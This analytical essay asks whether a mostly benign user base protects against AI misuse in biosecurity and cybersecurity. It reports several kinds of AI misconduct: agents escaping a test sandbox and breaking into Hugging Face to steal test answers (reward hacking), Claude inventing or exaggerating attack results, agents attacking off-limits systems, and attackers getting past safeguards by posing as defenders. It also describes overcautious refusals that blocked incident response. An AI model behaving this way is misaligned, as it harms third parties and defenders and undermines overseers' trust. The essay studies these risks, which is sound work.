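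The eradication of smallpox is the best example in biology of what a benign majority can do. But the campaign had several advantages that a future one may lack. Smallpox has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and the vaccine survives heat and gives long protection. The Soviet Union and the United States also cooperated despite their rivalry, and both supplied vaccine. Because the campaign succeeded, countries stopped vaccinating the public, so most people alive today have no protection if someone recreates the virus.

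### Can defenders do it in 100 days?

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024 that a covid vaccine within 100 days could have prevented about 8 million deaths, and about 11 million if governments had also invested in factories and health services.

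Parts of the plan already work. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025, researchers started a vaccine trial four days later because an experimental vaccine already existed and doses were already in the country. They would have no such head start against a virus from an unfamiliar family, and treatments have lagged behind vaccines, according to the mission's own progress reports. Funding has also become less certain since the American government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025.

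Even a 100-day fix lag is long for something that grows exponentially. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 new cases a week, and that number doubles every week. After 100 days there are about two million new cases a week. If people slow the spread so that the number doubles every two weeks, there are about 14,000 new cases a week.

People with no training can therefore do a lot to help defend against a pandemic before any remedy exists, by staying at home when ill, wearing masks or getting tested. Adam and colleagues rank drugs, protective equipment and such precautions above vaccines in the early phase of a pandemic. But the precautions require most of the population to take part, and people tire of them. They also work less well against a disease that spreads before symptoms appear.

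### Why have there been so few attacks?

Biological attacks have seldom worked, which is reassuring. Astral Codex Ten notes that the median death toll is zero among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, and that familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale up to mass killing. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill with salmonella, but none of them died.

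The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest example. It had trained scientists, a great deal of money and years to work, and it wanted to kill on a huge scale. In the early 1990s it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with either. In 1995 it released a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people. Aum's failures suggest that reading about a biological weapon is far from enough to make one that works. They also suggest that the benign majority did little to stop the biological attacks. When the cult released anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell, but the authorities learned what it was only years later.

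Motives probably matter as well. Most terrorists have goals that a pandemic would not advance, and a contagious disease would spread to their own families and supporters.

Governments have been much more successful than terrorists at making biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. In 1979, an anthrax leak from one of its military sites killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The malicious side can therefore be large, and a state can order well-meaning scientists to join it.

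Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked in 2020 which attackers matter most, in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* In their model, an attacker has to succeed at every step in a chain, and there are many weak attackers and few powerful ones. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose 10,000 weak attackers each have a 30% chance at every step, and five powerful ones have a 90% chance. If all of them try once, the expected numbers of successful attacks are:

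| Steps in the chain | 10,000 weak attackers | 5 powerful attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 81 | 3.3 |

Weak attackers, despite their numbers, hardly matter when an attack takes many steps, but they account for nearly all the danger when it takes few. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern, and also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits attackers. The record so far probably reflects the many steps an attack has required. Anything that reduces the number of steps could suddenly make that record a poor guide, which is why researchers have run trials of AI help for laboratory novices.

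### How much does a quiet record prove?

Genetic engineering is about 50 years old, and nobody has used it to deliberately cause a pandemic. If the chance of such an attack had been 20% a year, 50 years without one would have been almost impossible, so the record rules out estimates that high. But at 3% a year, there would still have been a 22% chance of no attack, and at 1% a year, no attack would have been more likely than not.

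The number of serious attempts to cause a pandemic is smaller still, perhaps fewer than ten. Even if ten groups had tried and all had failed, the true chance of success per attempt could be as high as one in four without making that result very surprising.

A median of zero is also a poor guide to harms of very unequal size. If 999 out of 1,000 attacks kill nobody and one kills ten million people, the median is zero deaths but the average is 10,000. Fraud and spam are so frequent that banks and email companies can measure whether their defences are improving. But if the yearly chance of a pandemic attack that kills ten million people were 1%, about nine decades out of ten would pass without one, even though the average would be 100,000 deaths a year.

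## Does a benign majority make malicious AI users harder to detect?

The journal that published the horsepox paper could not tell which of its readers meant harm. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can look at what its customers ask. But malicious customers are so rare that even with a very accurate detector, most of the people it flags are benign.

Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 10,000 are malicious, so the base rate of malicious users is one in 100,000. A detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 9,900 malicious users and 999,990 benign ones, so fewer than 1% of the users it flags are malicious. People who hear "99%" and forget the base rate expect nearly every flagged user to be malicious.

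Catching the last 1% of malicious users would hardly help, because the share of alarms that are real would stay at about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would raise that share to about half. As a rule of thumb, half of the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate is about equal to the proportion of users who are malicious.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked this out for programs that detect computer intrusions. He imagined a small office whose machines log 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a program catches every intrusion but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags 0.001%, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. At that lower rate, 58% would still be real if the program caught only 70% of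 intrusions.

Axelsson cited studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people no longer trust an alarm once half its alerts are false. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would log more harmless events and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. Similarly, if an AI service gained another billion benign users and no more malicious ones, its false alarms would double.

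This makes detection expensive but not hopeless. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged user, checking all 1,010,000 takes about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 90 people. A large AI company could afford that. But if the detector flagged that many new users every week, the company would need nearly 5,000 reviewers.

### Can a second check fix it?

A company doesn't have to act on a single alarm. It can check flagged users again, or run the detector only on people who are more likely to be malicious. In the invented example, these would be the results:

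| Method | Malicious users flagged | Benign users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
| Detector, then an equally good independent one | 9,801 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Detector, then a check of account history | 7,920 | 50,000 | 14% |
| Detector, on a million higher-risk users only | 4,950 | 995 | 83% |

The history check might look at an account's age and earlier requests. It is much weaker than the detector, and keeps 80% of the malicious users and 5% of the benign users that the detector flagged. The last row assumes that half of all malicious users are among a million people who ask for advanced help with hacking. The other half go undetected because nobody checks them.

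The second row's result depends on the two detectors making independent errors. A security tester who asks for exploit code probably looks like an attacker to both detectors. If the second detector wrongly flagged 20% of the benign users whom the first had wrongly flagged, 200,000 of them would remain, and under 5% of the flagged users would be malicious. The last row has a similar weakness, since many of those million people are security staff. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of them instead of 0.1%, the malicious share of flagged users would fall from 83% to about 20%.

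Account history can mislead too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI access keys from a victim and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A check of that key's history would have pointed to a legitimate customer.

A user's history is still worth checking, because people can spread misuse over many requests that each look innocuous, and a company that judges one message at a time may miss the pattern. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. They differ in how they orchestrate the AI's work, which is easier to see across a whole account than in a single question.

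Investigators can also start from evidence of harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts led to a much larger operation, built around a supposed expert community in Israel. Someone connected to a suspicious post is far more likely to be malicious than a random user, so starting from such posts avoids much of the base-rate problem. But this method finds malicious users after they have acted, which is acceptable for propaganda but much less acceptable for an attack with a pathogen.

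Spam filters get leads from the many recipients who report the spam they receive. People who ask a model for help with fraud have no reason to report the conversation, and their victims never see it. A larger benign majority of AI users therefore adds false alarms without adding many reports.

### What do AI companies disclose?

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The campaign site No AI Lockout, citing the company's figures, puts the number for the second half at 1.45 million. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026.

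An almost eightfold rise in six months does not show that malicious use rose eightfold. The 2026 page lists breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions as grounds for enforcement, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy. The later count may therefore include users with no malicious intent, such as a student who gets around a regional block. Anthropic may also have gained users or improved its detection, and one person can open many accounts.

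The companies' case reports give more detail about what malicious users do. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, a single criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. He could do more damage than thousands of other people who broke the terms of service, so the number of bans is a poor measure of harm.

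OpenAI also reports cases of misuse. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described how the company banned the accounts of a Cambodian operation that ran romance, fake investment and fake police scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that hid behind fake journalists and a think tank. Google similarly reported on the criminals who built an exploit to bypass two-factor authentication.

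Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so we can't use them to estimate what share of misuse is fraud or hacking.

False-alarm rates, meaning the share of benign users whom a detector flags, are much harder to find. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 3%, and the proportion was similar in the second half. This is a share of appeals rather than of benign users, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Many wrongly banned people never appeal, some malicious people do, and the staff who decide appeals make mistakes.

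Research on one type of detector comes closer to answering this question. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a filter meant to stop people from tricking a model into helping with dangerous weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic researchers reported in January 2026 that an improved version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day would still refuse 500,000 of them, presumably almost all by mistake. The figure covers only one filter, and it is a share of traffic, not of people.

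### How much misuse do they miss?

A company that bans 2,000 malicious users might have caught 20% of 10,000 or 50% of 4,000. The number of bans would rise if misuse increased or if the company detected more of it.

Each company also sees only part of what an attacker does, and that part may look harmless. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), malicious users rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. If one of those models has open weights and runs on the attacker's own computer, no company sees that part of the operation.

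Only one of the cases Anthropic reported in September involved malicious use of its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. That case was one of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic points to extra safeguards that make these models much less useful for harmful hacking. This is encouraging, but Anthropic would have reported the same thing if the people misusing these models were better at avoiding detection.

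A company can estimate how many malicious users it misses with the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose automatic detectors find 600 malicious users, investigators working separately find 200, and 60 people are on both lists. The detectors caught 60 of the investigators' 200, or 30%. If they caught 30% of all malicious users, there are about 2,000 in total, including 1,260 that neither method found. If both methods tend to catch the same clumsy people, the true number is higher. The company could also have testers pose as malicious users and count how many it catches, although real attackers may behave differently.

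Any such estimate would go out of date quickly. The Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether the security products protecting its victims had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Attackers can also experiment on an AI company's misuse filter, and a 99% detection rate may not last once they do.

### Who else might send the same message?

A model usually has to answer before anyone can investigate the user. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, has the model consider everyone who might plausibly send a given message. This makes sense because the model can't tell those people apart, so if it helps one of them, it will help the others who send the same message.

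The benign majority matters for this choice, but so does what each person would do with the answer. Let p be the share of senders who are malicious, b the average benefit to a benign sender, and h the average extra harm that a malicious sender can do with the answer. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − p) × b > p × h

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model which tricks pickpockets use, and 600 of them want to steal. The tricks are in any travel guide, so the answer helps each thief steal only $1 more on average. It saves each of the other 400, who are travellers, an average of $5. The benefit is $2,000 and the harm is $600, so the model should answer even though most of the people asking are malicious.

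Now suppose a million people ask for detailed help with making a virus more contagious, and all but one are honest researchers. Answering saves each researcher $100 worth of work, or about $100 million in total. It also raises the one malicious person's chance of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 10,000, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. When American regulators assess safety rules, they value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which puts the expected harm above $10 billion, or 100 times the benefit. The model should refuse, even though all but one of the people asking are benign.

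The second result depends heavily on how much the answer raises the chance of a pandemic, which nobody knows well. If it raised the chance by one in ten million instead, the expected harm would be one death, and the model should answer. People who agree on how rare malicious biologists are can therefore disagree about what a model should tell biologists, because they disagree about the size of this increase.

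Refusing also achieves less if another model will answer, as DeepSeek's did for Madhavapeddy. But this doesn't justify answering the question about viruses, since every company could give the same excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe made the same point about researchers who publish.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in some areas than in others. A company that answers too many hacking questions can see the damage and become stricter, but it may not get the chance to correct a mistake that leads to a pandemic.

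### Whom does a cautious model refuse?

The average false-alarm rate doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are distributed among users. Suppose five million of the billion users in the first example are biologists and security staff who work on defense, and they receive half of the million false alarms because their work sounds dangerous. One in ten of them would be wrongly flagged, compared with about one in 2,000 other users.

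This matters because the argument from numbers relies on some benign users doing defensive work. Mistakenly blocking someone looking for a recipe does society almost no harm, but blocking a software maintainer may leave a flaw open for longer. Astral Codex Ten cites Claude Fable's balking at a biology question as a sign of how worried Anthropic is about bioterrorism, and adds that the model has since become slightly more graceful about it.

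A model can't solve this by asking users what they do for a living. Suppose 90% of the real biologists who ask a question mention their job, and half of the malicious users claim the same job. Compared with everyone who asked, the ratio of benign to malicious users is only 1.8 times as high among those who say they are biologists. If the company checks credentials instead, and 90% of biologists pass but only 1% of malicious users do, the ratio is 90 times as high among those who pass.

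That is the idea behind verified access, in which a company gives people more help once it knows who they are. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals. Anthropic used a stricter version when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

In the virus example, a check this good would reduce the expected harm from 100 times the benefit to about the same size as the benefit. The remaining danger would come from people whose real credentials would get them through the check, such as Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him.

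Credentials are also weaker evidence of good intent in computer security than they seem. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had broken into and extorted. Those payments would make him look like a successful security researcher. A verified customer's access keys can also be stolen, as the other keys were, so a company still has to watch verified accounts.

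The opposite mistake is to leave out defenders who lack a well-known employer. A bank can easily prove what its security team does, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may have little evidence of their work besides the program itself. Many of the maintainers Madhavapeddy describes have no access to the strongest models. A company could let people prove that they control a piece of software and then help them search only that software, which would limit the damage if it trusted the wrong person.

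### Why did Anthropic stop releasing new models?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. In the same November essay, he disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he described as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

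*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a separate delay of at least six weeks before Anthropic starts training its next model. The delay is mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

A detector that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. In the base-rate example, the detector misses 100 of the 10,000 malicious users. If a new model lets each of them do ten times as much harm, it can miss only ten if total harm is to stay the same. A company can usually catch more malicious users by flagging more borderline cases, but this raises the number of false alarms. If the false-alarm rate tripled to 0.3%, the detector would flag about three million benign users. The company could accept refusing those users, accept more misuse,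 or delay the new model until it has a better detector.

Anthropic chose to wait, at some commercial cost. Waiting also harms safety, because defenders outside any special programme have to manage with older models. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, malicious users will probably get similar abilities within months of the closed models whatever Anthropic does, and they will be able to remove any classifier. If the pause lasted that long, ordinary defenders would have no head start.

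## How does AI change the effective number of attackers and defenders?

When a company decides who may use its model, it also affects how much attackers and defenders can do, which a count of people doesn't measure. If a machine lets each burglar in a town do the work of ten, five burglars are as much trouble as 50 used to be. The effective number of attackers is the number of unaided people who could do what the attackers and their machines do together, and the effective number of defenders is defined the same way. AI raises these numbers when it gives people skills they lacked or does work that used to need more people. Which side gains more also depends on who gets the best models first and who can afford to run them.

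### Can a chatbot train a beginner in the laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to teach themselves to make a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. A random half had the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

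This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference, because nine successes are too few to rule out even a 2.6-fold increase. A larger share of the AI group got through at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Human cell culture was learned by 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though it may have had no effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

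Beginners gained far more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts without it. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. But only ten people took the written tests, and participants knew whether they had AI.

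The two results are compatible if AI helps mainly with knowledge and planning, while beginners still fail at laboratory work. How much this protects people depends on how many steps AI doesn't help with and how hard those steps are. In the earlier example, 10,000 weak attackers each had a 30% chance at each of ten steps, and the expected number of successful attacks was 0.06. If AI made two of those steps certain, the expected number would rise to about 0.7, and if it made five certain, to about 24. But if the other five were laboratory steps at which a beginner had only a 5% chance each, the expected number would be about 0.003.

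Both studies tested models that are now well over a year old. Later models may be much better at coaching a beginner through a failed experiment, and they could do so from photographs. In the laboratory trial, 60% of the AI group already tried to get help this way.

Teaching beginners does less for defence in biology. Someone who learns to grow a virus still needs clinical trials, a factory and a regulator's approval to supply a vaccine. AI may greatly help existing vaccine developers, but they are few and easy to identify, so an AI company could give most of them that help without giving it to everyone.

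### Hackers with an AI partner

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a similar comparison in hacking, though not with beginners. They sorted 40 people into pairs with similar experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. They randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much newer model than those in the biology studies. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network.

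People and agents together could often do what neither usually managed alone. Thirteen of the 20 testers got into the internal part of the network with AI, compared with three without it. The agent working alone never got in, although it found 22 weaknesses, more than the average tester with AI.

Penetration testers are defenders, so this experiment is as much evidence of uplift for defenders as for attackers. Testers with AI found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for those without it. But 15 of the 20 testers with AI also attacked computers that were off limits, making 505 attempts in all, compared with eight attempts by two testers without AI. This is a problem for professionals, who may damage a client's systems or break the law, but it matters less to criminals, who are already acting without permission.

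Testers with AI also duplicated each other's findings more. Their results add up to about 306 findings, but only 104 different ones, so about two-thirds were repeats, compared with about 45% for testers without AI. Some of that difference arises because people who find more repeat each other more often, but Yu and colleagues also saw testers with the same model converge on the same lines of attack. The group without AI found sixteen weaknesses that the group with AI missed, and one of its members had the best individual score.

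### One operator, many agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

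AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. They mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack.

If people did 10–20% of the work, each person did the work of five to ten people. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle supervise 24 such attacks at once.

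In practice the agents needed more checking than that suggests. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. An operator running 24 unreliable agents has to check the claims of every one. Most of the roughly 30 targets also seem to have kept the attackers out.

These figures are Anthropic's own estimates, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. But the attackers relied mostly on free, standard hacking tools, so other groups could copy the method. Models have also improved since September 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The testers had turned off the models'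 safeguards, and the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, as a real company might. Still, the human operators' share of the work could probably fall below 10–20%.

Agents are also cheap to run. AISI built another simulated attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. For $12,000, an attacker could make 10,000 attempts with the cheaper model.

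An attacker with AI agents needs fewer accomplices, and accomplices have stopped some crimes by exposing them. If each accomplice independently has a 10% chance of going to the police or giving the plan away, the chance of exposure is 88% with 20 accomplices and 19% with two. An AI company may still notice what the agents are doing, as Anthropic did, unless the attacker runs them on private computers.

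### What did AI add to the Binance theft?

In October 2026, hackers took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's account. In June, an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool but installed malware instead. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a test assignment that contained hidden malware. By 20 October the hackers were moving to two more computers, and by 29 October they had reached the tools that control customers' money.

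In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two computers. The rest of the attack relied on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permissions, and Segal says "None of it required a model". If he is right, a company that gives its staff AI agents may gain effective defenders but also give an intruder something new to take over.

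Attackers can use AI even for attacks that don't require it. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. The main effect would be to increase the number of attempts, since AI makes it easier to invent another fake recruiter. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. A company that stops 98% of attempts still has about a 69% chance of failing at least once in 58 attempts.

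Segal, whose company sells a tool for spotting suspicious video calls, also points out that employees who suspect a fake job interview have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting that they were looking for another job. He does not claim that this happened at Binance, but many honest employees might each notice something and not report it for this reason. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish employees who report these interviews.

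### What does a ratio of people still measure?

Suppose five attackers each run 1,000 agents, and 5,000 defenders each run one. Defenders outnumber attackers 1,000 to one, but each side has 5,000 agents. If the agents are equally good, the ratio of people is almost useless for predicting which side can search more code or send more messages.

The number of people still matters in other ways. The number of malicious people limits how many will decide to attack somebody, and their low base rate among users makes them hard to detect. More benign people means more possible victims and more computers to patch, but also more people who might report a scam or notice, as Freund did, that a login took half a second too long.

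People also have authority that agents usually lack. A maintainer has to approve a patch, and a manager has to agree to shut down a system that customers are using. Binance says it lost time during the theft working out how to revoke access. Attackers can act without this kind of approval.

Waiting for approval could make agents more useful to attackers than to defenders, even if both sides have the same ones. If an attack takes 40 hours of work and one hour of decisions, and the defence takes 40 hours of work and 40 hours of waiting for approval, the defence takes about twice as long. If agents then do the work ten times as fast, the attack takes five hours and the defence 44, almost nine times as long. Defenders can avoid the wait by letting machines act without approval, as spam filters do, but then they have to accept more mistakes like CrowdStrike's.

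### Do defenders have more computing power and better models?

If AI agents do the work, the side with more money, more computing power and better models should have more effective workers. Large companies and governments have a large advantage over most criminals in all three, and AI developers can give them new models first. A contributor from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, writing in Fortune (2026), argues that defenders also know their own code, logs and history, so they can get more out of the same model. The contributor concludes that defenders "should win" where they can use these tools first and on a large scale.

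The argument that defenders have more total resources is stronger than the argument from headcount, but totals can mislead. Suppose 100,000 organisations each spend $1,000 on AI for defence, or $100 million in total, and one criminal group spends $1 million. The defenders together spend 100 times as much as the group. But if the group picks 100 targets, it can spend $10,000 on each, which is ten times what each target spends on defence.

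Defenders can pool their money when thousands of organisations use the same program. One search for flaws and one patch can serve them all, so the full $100 million could go towards protecting each of them. Pooling would help much less against badly chosen passwords, excessive permissions or gullible employees, because these differ from one organisation to the next. Hackers got into Binance through weaknesses like these, even though it was rich.

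Developers can also favour defenders by choosing who gets a model. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, which it called a head start, and Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale attacks more likely. In November OpenAI introduced a model for finding and fixing flaws, and it is also giving access to trusted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which would address the straying in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

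Governments can also block access to a model, which keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), American officials invoked export controls in June to stop Anthropic from distributing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards against hacking.

### How long does a head start last?

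When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The head start ends when anyone can download a comparable model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated a similar gap for a newer model. Then AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match a Mythos model on AISI's new simulated networks.

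| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, latest | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap "has broadly held" |

The lead narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 but seems to have been fairly steady since. The Decoder describes an American government analysis in which Chinese models, many of them open-weight, kept improving but stayed behind American ones. When progress is fast, a few months can make a large difference to what a model can do, as they did for OpenAI's models on AISI's hardest network. A lead of the same number of months may therefore help defenders more than it did a year ago.

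Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Organisations that received Mythos Preview in April had about seven months before anyone could download a model of that class. Seven months is plenty of time for a browser maker to find a flaw, fix it and update its users' computers, but it was too little for many volunteer maintainers, who in November still hadn't patched most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by May. Everyone outside the programme had even less time, because they had to wait for patches from those in it.

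Lambert (2026), who has long argued for open models, wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* in response to "Black October", a wave of critical flaws disclosed that October. He thinks the risks have started to become real, but also that more people and money are going into patching, which looks to him like "the system working". He expects the rise in disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off.

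### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and reached some of its internal data and passwords. Five days after the company disclosed the breach, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had reduced its models' usual refusals to test how well they could hack. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

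As far as anyone knows, nobody involved was malicious. Counting malicious users would therefore have given zero attackers, but a real company still had to fight off thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

Hugging Face's own AI monitoring flagged the attack, and staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the material to leading commercial models. It included real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the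 records never left the company's systems.

Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission", and called open source the fastest way to give defenders what attackers already have. His business depends on open models, but others agreed. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the safeguards had impaired defence. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thought the incident was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

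The Hugging Face incident is a strong case for giving defenders access to capable models. Hugging Face needed a model that would read an attacker's commands, and it got one because Z.ai had published the weights. But an account that Anthropic or OpenAI had approved in advance might have worked too, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders. Hugging Face writes that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

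Supporters of open weights can reply that nobody knows in advance who will need such an account. If a well-known AI company did not have working access when it was attacked, a regional hospital probably won't either. A defender who can't send passwords and patient records to another company also needs a model they can run privately. These are good reasons to want at least some capable open-weight models, but they give less reason to think a hospital would benefit, since it would also need suitable computers and somebody who knew how to use the model during an emergency.

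The case also shows only what one defender gained. Deciding whether everyone should have such a model requires an estimate of what attackers would gain from the same release, which this incident can't provide. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, with safeguards that OpenAI had relaxed. Someone who wanted to do the same thing on purpose would need a model without safeguards, and people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

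### When publication completes the harm

Hugging Face had time to close the hole, replace its passwords and rebuild its computers, but some misuse leaves defenders no time to respond. In early January 2026, people on the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in tiny bikinis or nearly naked. Some asked for the same with photographs of children. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children.

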